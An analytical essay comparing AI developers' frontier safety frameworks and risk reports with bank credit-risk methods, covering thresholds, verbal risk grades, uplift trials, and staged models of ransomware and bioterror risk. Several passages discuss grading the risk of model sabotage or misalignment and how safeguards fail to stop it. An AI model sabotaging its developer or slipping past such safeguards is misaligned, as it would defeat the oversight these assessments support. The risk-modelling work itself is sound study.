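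Anthropic therefore introduced a harder test, described in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. It consists of problems that the company's staff had already solved, excluding those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could diagnose reliably. Mythos 5 found the cause of 50.3% of these problems, and Model 2 found the cause of 62.8%. The company thinks a model able to replace its whole research staff would score about 85%.

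The two scores are enough to rank Model 2 above Mythos 5 on this test. To conclude that Model 2 is still short of replacing the staff, Anthropic also needs the 85% figure to be roughly right. If the true figure were 60%, Model 2 would already be past it, and no one could detect the mistake from the ranking.

The company had run into a similar difficulty in February. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI-research threshold, but added that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response because the company could still compare models when it could no longer place the cutoff with confidence, though it will occasionally lead to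 an unnecessary report.

### Double the rate of progress

Of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for AI research comes closest to being numerical. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the latter, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, and research automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

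Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the "effective" scale of their models grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year. This is stricter than doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

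Anthropic has clarified the definition twice since February. In April it specified that it meant the progress of AI capabilities, not the output of researchers. In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Both clarifications are reasonable, but someone who made a forecast about the threshold in February may have had a different event in mind.

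In November the company announced in an amended prospectus for its share offering that the threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, since the assessment covers a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

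A forecast triggered this threshold. Anthropic can take precautions before any model has shown the dangerous property, which is the purpose of a safety buffer. But a forecast that triggers a safeguard should come with a probability, and the policy doesn't specify how confident the company has to be before it "expects" a doubling.

That omission matters when the evidence is close to the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the pace of research at Anthropic with access to internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress was running at roughly twice the earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. On this estimate, the true rate is about as likely to be below double as above it. A company that acts on a 10% chance of a doubling would already have acted, while one that requires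 90% confidence would still be waiting. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) interprets the same evidence as showing that the threshold had been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this study. METR's own *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by July.

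Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning. In the passage of the August report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic is most concerned about a year in which effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. With the ninefold baseline from the policy's example, that is about 3.1 to 10.5 years of ordinary progress in one year. The buffer between the warning and the near end of that range is therefore the gap between a doubling of the pace and a little over a tripling. This is not very wide, given that METR's interval alone runs from 1.3 to 3.

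### The sixfold buffer

Under the first version of the policy, from 2023, the company's tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below a dangerous threshold even if its effective scale grew sixfold. To establish this buffer, testers have to know where the threshold lies on their test and predict how a much larger model would score.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. It explained that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal for the time being, because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

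Anthropic's new policy replaced the sixfold requirement with "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance. Anthropic explained in its changelog that specific methods may become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

The first reason is a good argument against a buffer measured in scale. At the ninefold yearly growth in the example above, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. If the pace of progress doubles, it takes about five, so the same buffer gives the company half as much time to build safeguards. A buffer measured in months would be more useful, but the company would still need a forecast to set it.

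The second reason describes the science honestly, but it doesn't mean the company should stop making numerical predictions. Anthropic could have kept making them and stopped relying on them for decisions. Somebody could check a prediction for a model of six times the scale once such a model exists. If Anthropic had written down a range each time, even a very wide one, it would by now have a small record of how often the results fell inside. An informal estimate can be just as honest, but it is rarely specific enough for a later result to contradict.

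### What "very low" means

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its policy requires it to analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. This part of the policy calls for a full probability, but the company describes the risk in words.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated new kinds of weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The table of these ratings contains no numbers.

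The grade for dangerous behaviour by the models themselves, which Anthropic first called sabotage and later misalignment, has changed as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and other models | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low (the summary first had "low") |
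| August | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In April, Anthropic could rank the new model as riskier than its predecessors while leaving it in the same grade. That ranking is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model was slightly riskier or five times as risky.

The June entry comes from a correction that Anthropic (2026) made to the document accompanying Mythos 5. The grade was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the main text, so the company changed the summary to match. The slip is understandable, because the company had evidently used "low" in its February report as a general description that included "very low". It described the risks as "low" for each of its priority threats, although it had graded three of the four "very low" in the table just above. Two months after the June correction, the difference between "low" and "very low" made headlines.

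According to Axios, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for its August change from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz adds that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

Raising an estimate because of uncertainty is defensible. If a developer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, the cost-loss calculation should use the average, 1.05%, which is about ten times the lower value. But someone who sees only the new grade can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the danger has grown or has merely become less sure that it is small. The two call for different responses, because more testing can reduce uncertainty but can't make a dangerous model safe.

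Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) section by section and saw no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", so he called the conclusion "kind of vibey". The report's contents list gives the same impression, with claims that something is "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "likely to be mitigated". These terms are like a bank's rating grades without the probabilities of default.

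### Multiplying words

The lack of numbers is more awkward in August than it was in February, because Anthropic now has something close to a formula. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains it. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds that it already knows about, unknown kinds that affect a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular situations. It then splits the risk from each into three factors:

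risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

This is the right calculation, and it resembles the bank's formula for expected loss. But the company fills in the factors with words rather than numbers. For unknown misalignment that affects behaviour broadly, the post lists the probability as "very low" and the unstopped share as "somewhat low", and gives no grade for the harm.

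Suppose one reader takes "very low" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat low" to mean 20%, while another takes them to mean 2% and 50%. Multiplying the two numbers gives the first reader a 0.02% chance of misalignment that safeguards fail to stop, and the second a 1% chance. These estimates differ by a factor of 50, although neither reader has misread anything. If an extra safeguard is worthwhile when that chance is above 0.1%, only the second reader would insist on it.

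Anthropic does give a number for severity. In February it wrote that it was prioritising forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large amount, for example by half. If that likelihood is otherwise 2%, successful sabotage would add one percentage point. The risk the models add is that point multiplied by the chance of successful sabotage, which the company calls "very low". Yet it concluded from verbal grades like this one that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Whether they do depends on how the small probability compares with the enormous loss, and "very low" is too imprecise to make that comparison.

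There is a case for verbal grades, because a figure such as 0.3% would suggest a precision that nobody has, and journalists would repeat it without the caveats. Anthropic could address this by defining each grade as a range, such as 0.1% to 1% a year for "low". The ranges might be badly wrong, but outsiders could dispute them.

Even verbal grades can turn out to be mistaken, and finding the mistake doesn't require an attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its protections. Its February grade for weapons risk had rested on an assumption about the safeguards that turned out to be false, so in August the company changed the grade from "very low" to "low".

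### Early warnings and decisions under doubt

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated to version 3.1 in April 2026, is based on critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also includes tracked capability levels. The company uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching a critical level.

To place such an alarm, a developer has to allow for what could happen before the next round of tests, and for any ability that the present round failed to bring out:

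alert level = critical level − growth before the next test − ability the test missed

Suppose the critical level corresponds to 80 points on some test, models might gain 8 points before the next round, and better elicitation might add 10. The developer should then set its alarm at 62. It shouldn't use its best guesses for the two allowances, because if 8 points is the typical growth, the alarm will come too late about half the time, unless the elicitation allowance is larger than needed. For growth, the developer needs a figure that will be exceeded only rarely, say in one round out of twenty, and choosing it requires estimating a probability.

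Whether growth stayed within the allowance is also unusually easy to check, because a developer that tests its models every few months finds out each time. Ability that the test missed is harder to check, because it comes to light only if somebody later finds a better way of using the same model. GPT-4 Turbo's score on a security benchmark rose from 5% to 71% once it had better tools, which suggests that an allowance of 10 points may be far too small.

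OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented routes. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework requires safeguards before release for both levels, and also during development for Critical capability.

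OpenAI has often had to decide how to treat a model without knowing which side of these cutoffs it was on. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026 it was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, according to Axios. Anthropic similarly gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model needed them.

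"We cannot rule it out" is a statement about probability without a number. Nobody can rule anything out completely, so the developer must have in mind some chance small enough to ignore. The cost-loss rule shows what that chance should be. Let q be the chance that the model is past the threshold, and suppose for simplicity that a model below it is harmless. If an unprotected model past the threshold would cause an expected loss of 40, and a fully effective safeguard costs 10, the safeguard is worthwhile when q is above 10/40, or 25%. If the expected loss is 200, the safeguard is worthwhile when q is above 5%.

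Under a threshold rule, precaution is therefore the right choice when the loss is large compared with the cost of the safeguard. Astra is a harder case than the ChatGPT agent, because delaying a model costs more than adding filters for biology questions. OpenAI may well have been right both times, but outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard because it didn't state q.

If a developer protects a model because it might be dangerous, the developer has less reason to keep testing whether it is. It should still finish the tests after the safeguards are in place, because it would learn the most about its own judgement from the doubtful cases.

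### The European code and the Californian law

According to GovAI, companies' frontier safety frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The European Union has gone furthest in asking for forecasts. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. Under Measure 1.1, they also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

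This is a capability forecast whose outcome will be known within a reasonable time, so it is much closer to a bank's probability of default than a grade like "very low" is. Of the two permitted forms, a set of probabilities is more useful than a bare range of dates. If a developer gives a 10% chance for 2027, 50% for 2028 and 40% for later, others can score those probabilities against what happens. A developer that writes only "between 2027 and 2029" has not said how likely it thinks 2026 is. If it added that it was 80% sure of the range, others could count how often such ranges turned out right.

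Measure 1.1 also allows developers to draw on surveys and on forecasts they make with other companies. Pooling outcomes would help with the shortage of data, because five developers with three models each would have fifteen outcomes to learn from instead of three. Those fifteen would be less informative than fifteen independent outcomes, because all five developers use similar methods and chips, and a single breakthrough could make all their forecasts too late at once. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as reaching a tier, since one company's highest tier may be another's second highest.

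The Code is more lenient about estimates of the risk itself. Developers must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they may do so in numbers or in words. They can use a score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a matrix with percentages and sums in euros. The verbal grades in Anthropic's reports would therefore meet the format requirement. Accepting less than a full probability is probably realistic for now.

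The Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the limits of their assessments, and the Code's examples include tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. To take account of historical accuracy, a developer has to keep its old forecasts and compare them with what happened. A developer that predicted capabilities a year later than they arrived should leave a larger margin than one whose forecasts were right.

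California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a transparency law. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars' worth of damage. Its only requirement on likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material", which could describe a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

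## Defining the event and turning a test score into a probability

Nobody can check a claim that a risk is "foreseeable and material" against events, because two people could look back on the same year and disagree about whether the risk existed. A forecast needs an outcome that both its author and critics would recognise.

### What banks count as a default

Under the Basel rules, a borrower is in default once it falls more than 90 days behind on a material debt to the bank, or once the bank considers it unlikely to pay in full unless the bank takes steps such as seizing collateral. The rules list signs that a borrower is unlikely to pay, such as a bankruptcy filing or the sale of the loan at a material loss. Basel II let national supervisors extend the 90 days to as many as 180 for some kinds of loan, so two banks with identical borrowers could report different default rates.

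A bank can simply count the days a payment is late, but deciding that a borrower is "unlikely to pay" takes judgement, which gives the bank some room to delay recognising a default. The definition still works well because defaults are common enough to count, the bank learns the outcome within the forecast period, and a defaulted loan usually costs money. Some borrowers default and later repay everything, so banks estimate the loss on default separately. In effect, the Basel Committee chose an event that can lead to harm and left the harm itself to a second estimate.

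### Four events a developer could forecast

An AI developer could choose an event at several points along its own path to harm.

| Event | How often it happens | How soon the developer knows | Distance from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a benchmark cutoff | Several times a year | Days | Far: no attacker and no victim |
| A model completes an expert's task | Less often | Days to weeks | Nearer: real work, but nobody using it to attack |
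| People do measurably better with the model in a trial | A few times a year at most | Months | Nearer still: real people, but a harmless stand-in task |
| Somebody causes serious harm with the model | Rarely or never | Months or years, if anyone notices | None |

Forecasts about benchmark cutoffs can be checked quickly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, in May 2024, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025. A forecast of "half of Cybench by the end of 2025" would therefore have had a clear result on time. But on BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, the best system the paper cites completed only 12.5% of the tasks. A forecaster who was right about Cybench could still have been badly wrong about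 how well AI systems would do on real software.

The definition has to cover more than the score. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, lists what a benchmark result depends on besides the model: the version of the test, the prompts and tools, the computing budget for each attempt, the judge and the date. If a forecast leaves the budget open, it can come true because somebody paid for more attempts. (A different budget can even change which of two models comes out ahead.)

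People care most about real incidents, but estimates are hard to validate against them. There are no catastrophes to count, and even fairly common incidents are poorly documented. Murray and colleagues note that victims of cyberattacks often keep quiet, and that attackers reveal little, mostly about their successes.

The best counterpart to a loan default is probably a model completing an expert task, or a measured gain in people's performance when they use the model in a trial. Neither is itself harm, so the developer must also estimate the harm that could follow, as a bank estimates its losses from a default.

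### What uplift trials measure

Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they have the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio:

uplift = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

They recommend comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Without the AI-alone condition, researchers can't tell whether people improved the model's answers or made them worse.

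The ratio of success rates with and without AI makes studies easy to compare, but estimating risk requires both rates. An increase from 0.1% to 0.5% is a fivefold uplift, and so is an increase from 10% to 50%. Among a thousand people who try, the first adds four successes and the second adds 400. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model has created a new capability. But in a small trial, the control group can easily have no successes by chance. If 7% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of ten will have no successes about half the time.

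The choice of task matters at least as much as the formula that turns a score into a probability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with an expert baseline, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

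Laboratory work gave a less dramatic result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of novices doing hands-on laboratory work. Earlier trials were short or had ten participants or fewer. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that only 7% of the internet-only group succeeded at three core laboratory tasks, and that language models helped less than most forecasters had expected. A developer that had defined its event as "novices become four times better at biology" would have seen the event occur in computer-based tasks and could easily have assumed that it would also occur in the laboratory.

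Low success rates also mean that trials need more participants. Vaccaro and colleagues want a trial to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. If 7% succeed unaided, meeting this standard takes roughly 50 people in each group for a fivefold uplift and nearly 500 for a doubling. If the number of attackers stays the same, doubling their success rate doubles the number of successful attacks, so a fivefold uplift seems too lax as a general standard. A trial with 50 people per group can find "no significant difference" even when the risk has increased substantially.

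Trials also take months, while models change within weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worryingly high. This is sensible, but there are few trials, and each adds only one or a few points to the regression. They face a similar problem with the safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, which are needed because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. They suggest that results on the safe task should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. A stand-in that just met this standard would leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and the dangerous task itself would still be untested.

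### Weak tests, full marks and missing incidents

Even a well-defined event can go unrecorded if weak elicitation hides an ability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability, and that a hurried test would reveal it half the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18%. If the test would reveal the ability 95% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 2%. The records show "not capable" in either case, so a developer with weak tests will wrongly conclude that its forecasts were too high.

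Human trials have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full capability. A determined attacker with months to practise might do better. The measured uplift of 4.16 is therefore better evidence of what untrained users gain than of the maximum possible gain.

A saturated test, on which models already get nearly full marks, can't show whether a forecast of further progress was right. Murray and colleagues describe a model's ability by the hardest benchmark task it can complete, and estimate risk from that. A model that can complete all the tasks gets their highest estimate, and a model twice as capable would get the same one.

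When a new test replaces a saturated one, their scores can't be compared unless somebody links the two scales. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Costa compared seven models that had scores on two versions of it. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, though with only seven models the true factor could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. A company that set its threshold on the old version therefore couldn't use the same number on the new one.

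The third problem is that safeguards prevent the events that would have tested the estimate. Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants. If a bank turns down everyone with a score below 500, it never sees whether those people would have repaid, so it can only guess their probability of default from the people it accepted. Some lenders check whether rejected applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere. Others lend to a small random sample of the people they would normally reject, and accept the extra losses in exchange for the information.

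Suppose a developer estimates a 3% chance that a model without safeguards would cause a serious incident this year, then adds safeguards that stop 90% of incidents. The chance of a year without a serious incident is 99.7% if the estimate is right and 99.97% if the true risk was ten times lower. Going a year without one would therefore provide almost no evidence about which figure was right.

A developer cannot copy the lender's random sample by deliberately releasing a few dangerous models without safeguards. But it can test the model with its safeguards off, record the attempts that the safeguards block, and watch what people do with models of similar ability whose weights anyone can download, much as a bank looks at other lenders' records. In each case, it should forecast the risk with and without safeguards separately, because its own incident record will reflect only the risk with safeguards.

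### From a score to a probability, and correcting the base rate

Once a bank has scores and outcomes, it can fit a curve through them. A common choice is logistic regression, which works with odds: the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% probability is odds of 0.25. The regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds of default) = a + b × score

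The bank finds the values of a and b that best fit its past borrowers. It can then convert any score into a PD.

The curve carries the base rate of the data behind it. Suppose 10% of the borrowers in those data defaulted, but the bank now expects only 1% to default. It can rescale the odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

A base rate of 10% is odds of 1/9, and 1% is odds of 1/99, so the bank divides everyone's odds by 11. For a borrower whose score implied a probability of 20%, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0227, which is a probability of about 2.2%.

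| Borrower | PD where the base rate is 10% | PD where the base rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 0.5% |
| Y | 20% | 2.2% |
| Z | 60% | 12% |

The correction subtracts the same amount (about 2.4) from everyone's log odds, so the order stays the same. It changes a in the formula but not b. Dividing the probabilities by ten would have been wrong, especially at the top, where borrower Z would have got 6% instead of 12%.

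This correction is right only if the score still separates defaulters from other borrowers in the same way. Tasche contrasts two reasons why a default rate might change. In one, the economy improves and borrowers at every score become less likely to default, so the bank should rescale. In the other, the risk at each score stays the same but the mix of borrowers changes, for example because many weak firms have left. Scores are then better on average and already reflect the lower default rate, so rescaling would count the improvement twice.

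For AI the correction usually goes the other way, and it can be large. Suppose a developer fits a curve to older models, one in ten of which could complete some expert task, and the curve gives a new model a 20% probability of being able to do it. If half of the new generation can do the task, the corrected probability is 69%. But the developer is trying to forecast that share, so it has to make a judgement about it before it can apply the correction. The other assumption is also doubtful. If developers have since trained their models on similar questions, a high score may no longer indicate the same ability, and rescaling the odds will not fix that.

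### A ransomware attack, stage by stage

Even a well-calibrated probability that a model can do something isn't a probability of harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate. To get from the score to the risk estimate, an analyst can write out a scenario, split it into stages, and estimate each stage.

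Murray and colleagues did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. In their most detailed example, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into small and medium-sized companies, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom. They first estimated the chance that each stage of the attack succeeds without useful help from AI.

| Stage | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
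| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping control of the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Getting the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60–90% |
| All nine stages | 6.4% | |

The 6.4% is the product of the nine best estimates. Multiplying them is valid only if each is the chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded. If two stages each succeed half the time, but always against the same badly defended companies, the chance of passing both is 50%, not 25%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study of an attack on large corporations, also told its participants to assume that the attacker had completed the earlier steps.

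Murray and colleagues estimated yearly damage by multiplying the chance of success by their estimates of the number of such groups (10), the attempts each group makes per year (200) and the damage per success (about $0.8 million). That gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million of damage a year.

The uncertainty depends heavily on whether the errors are correlated. If every stage were at its 5th percentile, an attempt would succeed 0.1% of the time, and if every stage were at its 95th, 43% of the time. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the 90% range narrows to roughly 2–20%. If one mistaken belief, such as too much faith in companies' defences, affects every stage, the range of 0.1–43% is more realistic. For the estimates with AI, Murray and colleagues drew random values for all the factors and multiplied them, repeating this 100,000 times. They took all the values in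 each repetition from the same expert, so that if an expert was optimistic about every factor, the result reflected it.

To account for AI, nine cybersecurity experts looked at benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated each factor for attackers with an AI that could complete them. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. This took so much work that they covered only the ransomware scenario. For the others, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On ransomware, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase from the simulated ones.

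Based on the simulated experts' estimates, the 90% range for annual damage from this kind of ransomware was $9 million to $1.7 billion with the best AI of late 2025, and $30 million to $2.9 billion with an AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks. Both ends are higher for the stronger AI, so the ranking is plausible, but the top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and think comparisons are more useful.

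Even comparisons can be wrong. In two of the nine scenarios, the expected damage fell when attackers got AI. The simulated experts argued that clumsy tools could slow skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average on its own.

### Which links rest on data

| Link in the ransomware model | Baseline estimate | Main support |
|---|---|---|
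| Number of groups | 10 (1 to 40) | Industry figures combined with assumptions |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 (75 to 500) | Mostly judgement |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Judgement, informed by surveys of companies' defences |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Industry surveys, which often disagree |
| Effect of AI on all of these | No baseline | Judgement by people or a language model |
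| Effect of safeguards | Not included | None: attackers have full access to the AI |

Murray and colleagues combined data and judgement to estimate the number of attempts a year. They calculated 150 from working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated, then settled on 200. The figures of 350 and 400 both assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, they would be about 550 and 625.

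One check does use real outcomes. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these groups, they would collect about $600 million a year, and known ransom payments in 2024 came to $813 million. This supports the overall scale of the estimates. But half as many attempts with twice the chance of success would give the same total, so the check can't confirm the number of attempts or the chance of success separately. It also doesn't measure what AI adds.

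Expert review is another safeguard against bad estimates. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes a test in which the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three, which is good evidence that the reviewer was paying attention but weaker evidence that the other nine probabilities were right.

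### From a laboratory trial to an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts from a hypothetical result that a trial could produce, in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%, and can also help plan an attack. Righetti then asks how much this would raise the yearly chance that an individual or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic.

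The model multiplies the number of people of each type by the share who could make the virus, the share nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack spreads. A sixth estimate covers deaths. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1.0%, because most of the newly able people are graduates without laboratory doctorates, who Righetti assumes are much less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates assume no safeguards.

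A trial could supply only one of the six estimates directly. Righetti bases the others on past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and forecasts. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% around the 1.0%. The 1.0% is a median, but the cost-loss rule uses an average, which is higher because the range is so skewed. If the estimate followed a lognormal, a common skewed distribution, the average would be around 3%. A developer with a 2% cutoff would then make the wrong decision if it used the median.

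Eleven reviewers, six of them subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave their own estimates, and the median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. A separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the effect of several hypothetical AI abilities, and the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. In all three cases the risk grows five- to sevenfold. This agreement is some evidence for an increase of that size, but Righetti's reviewers were responding to Righetti's report, and none of these figures has been tested against actual outcomes.

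They aren't estimates of the same event either. Righetti counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and start with an attack by at most five people acting on their own. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the survey's event as a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. If one person started an epidemic that killed 50,000, it would meet Righetti's definition but be too small for the survey's. An epidemic that killed 200,000 and was started by a government's weapons programme would meet only the survey's definition.

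## Measuring how well a score ranks

Once a bank or an AI developer has chosen an event and knows which cases had it, it can measure how well its scores ranked those cases. The usual measures are all based on whether a case with the event scored as riskier than a case without it.

### Ten borrowers and three defaults

Suppose a bank ranks ten borrowers from riskiest to safest, and the borrowers ranked 1, 2 and 5 default. The bank goes down the list and keeps a running count of defaulters and non-defaulters.

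| Place | Defaulted? | Share of all borrowers so far | Share of defaulters so far (hit rate) | Share of non-defaulters so far (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | Yes | 20% | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | No | 30% | 67% | 14% |
| 4 | No | 40% | 67% | 29% |
| 5 | Yes | 50% | 100% | 29% |
| 6 to 10 | No | rises to 100% | 100% | rises to 100% |

The cumulative accuracy profile plots the hit rate against the share of all borrowers. With a worthless score, the first 30% of the list would contain about 30% of the defaulters, so the curve would follow the diagonal. A perfect score would put the three defaulters at the top, so the curve would reach 100% after three borrowers. The accuracy ratio is the area between the bank's curve and the diagonal, divided by the same area for the perfect curve. If the bank joins its points with straight lines, the two areas are 0.283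 and 0.35, and the accuracy ratio is 0.81.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which came to banking from signal detection and medicine, plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each possible cutoff. If the bank treated the first five borrowers as likely defaulters, it would catch all three defaulters and wrongly suspect two of the seven others. The AUC is the area under this curve, here 0.905.

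The bank can also get the AUC by counting pairs. Matching each of the three defaulters with each of the seven non-defaulters makes 21 pairs. The defaulter ranks as riskier in 19 of them, and the exceptions pair the defaulter in fifth place with the non-defaulters in third and fourth. Dividing 19 by 21 gives 0.905 again. Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche (2003), in *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems*, show that the area always equals this share, with tied pairs counting half. The AUC is therefore the chance of picking the defaulter from a random pair by choosing the one with the worse score, or tossing a coin if the scores are equal.

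### Why the accuracy ratio is 2 × AUC − 1

Tasche describes the accuracy ratio as the probability that a random pair is in the right order minus the probability that it is in the wrong order. In the example this is 19/21 − 2/21 = 17/21, or 0.81. If there are no ties, the second probability is 1 − AUC, so the accuracy ratio is 2 × AUC − 1.

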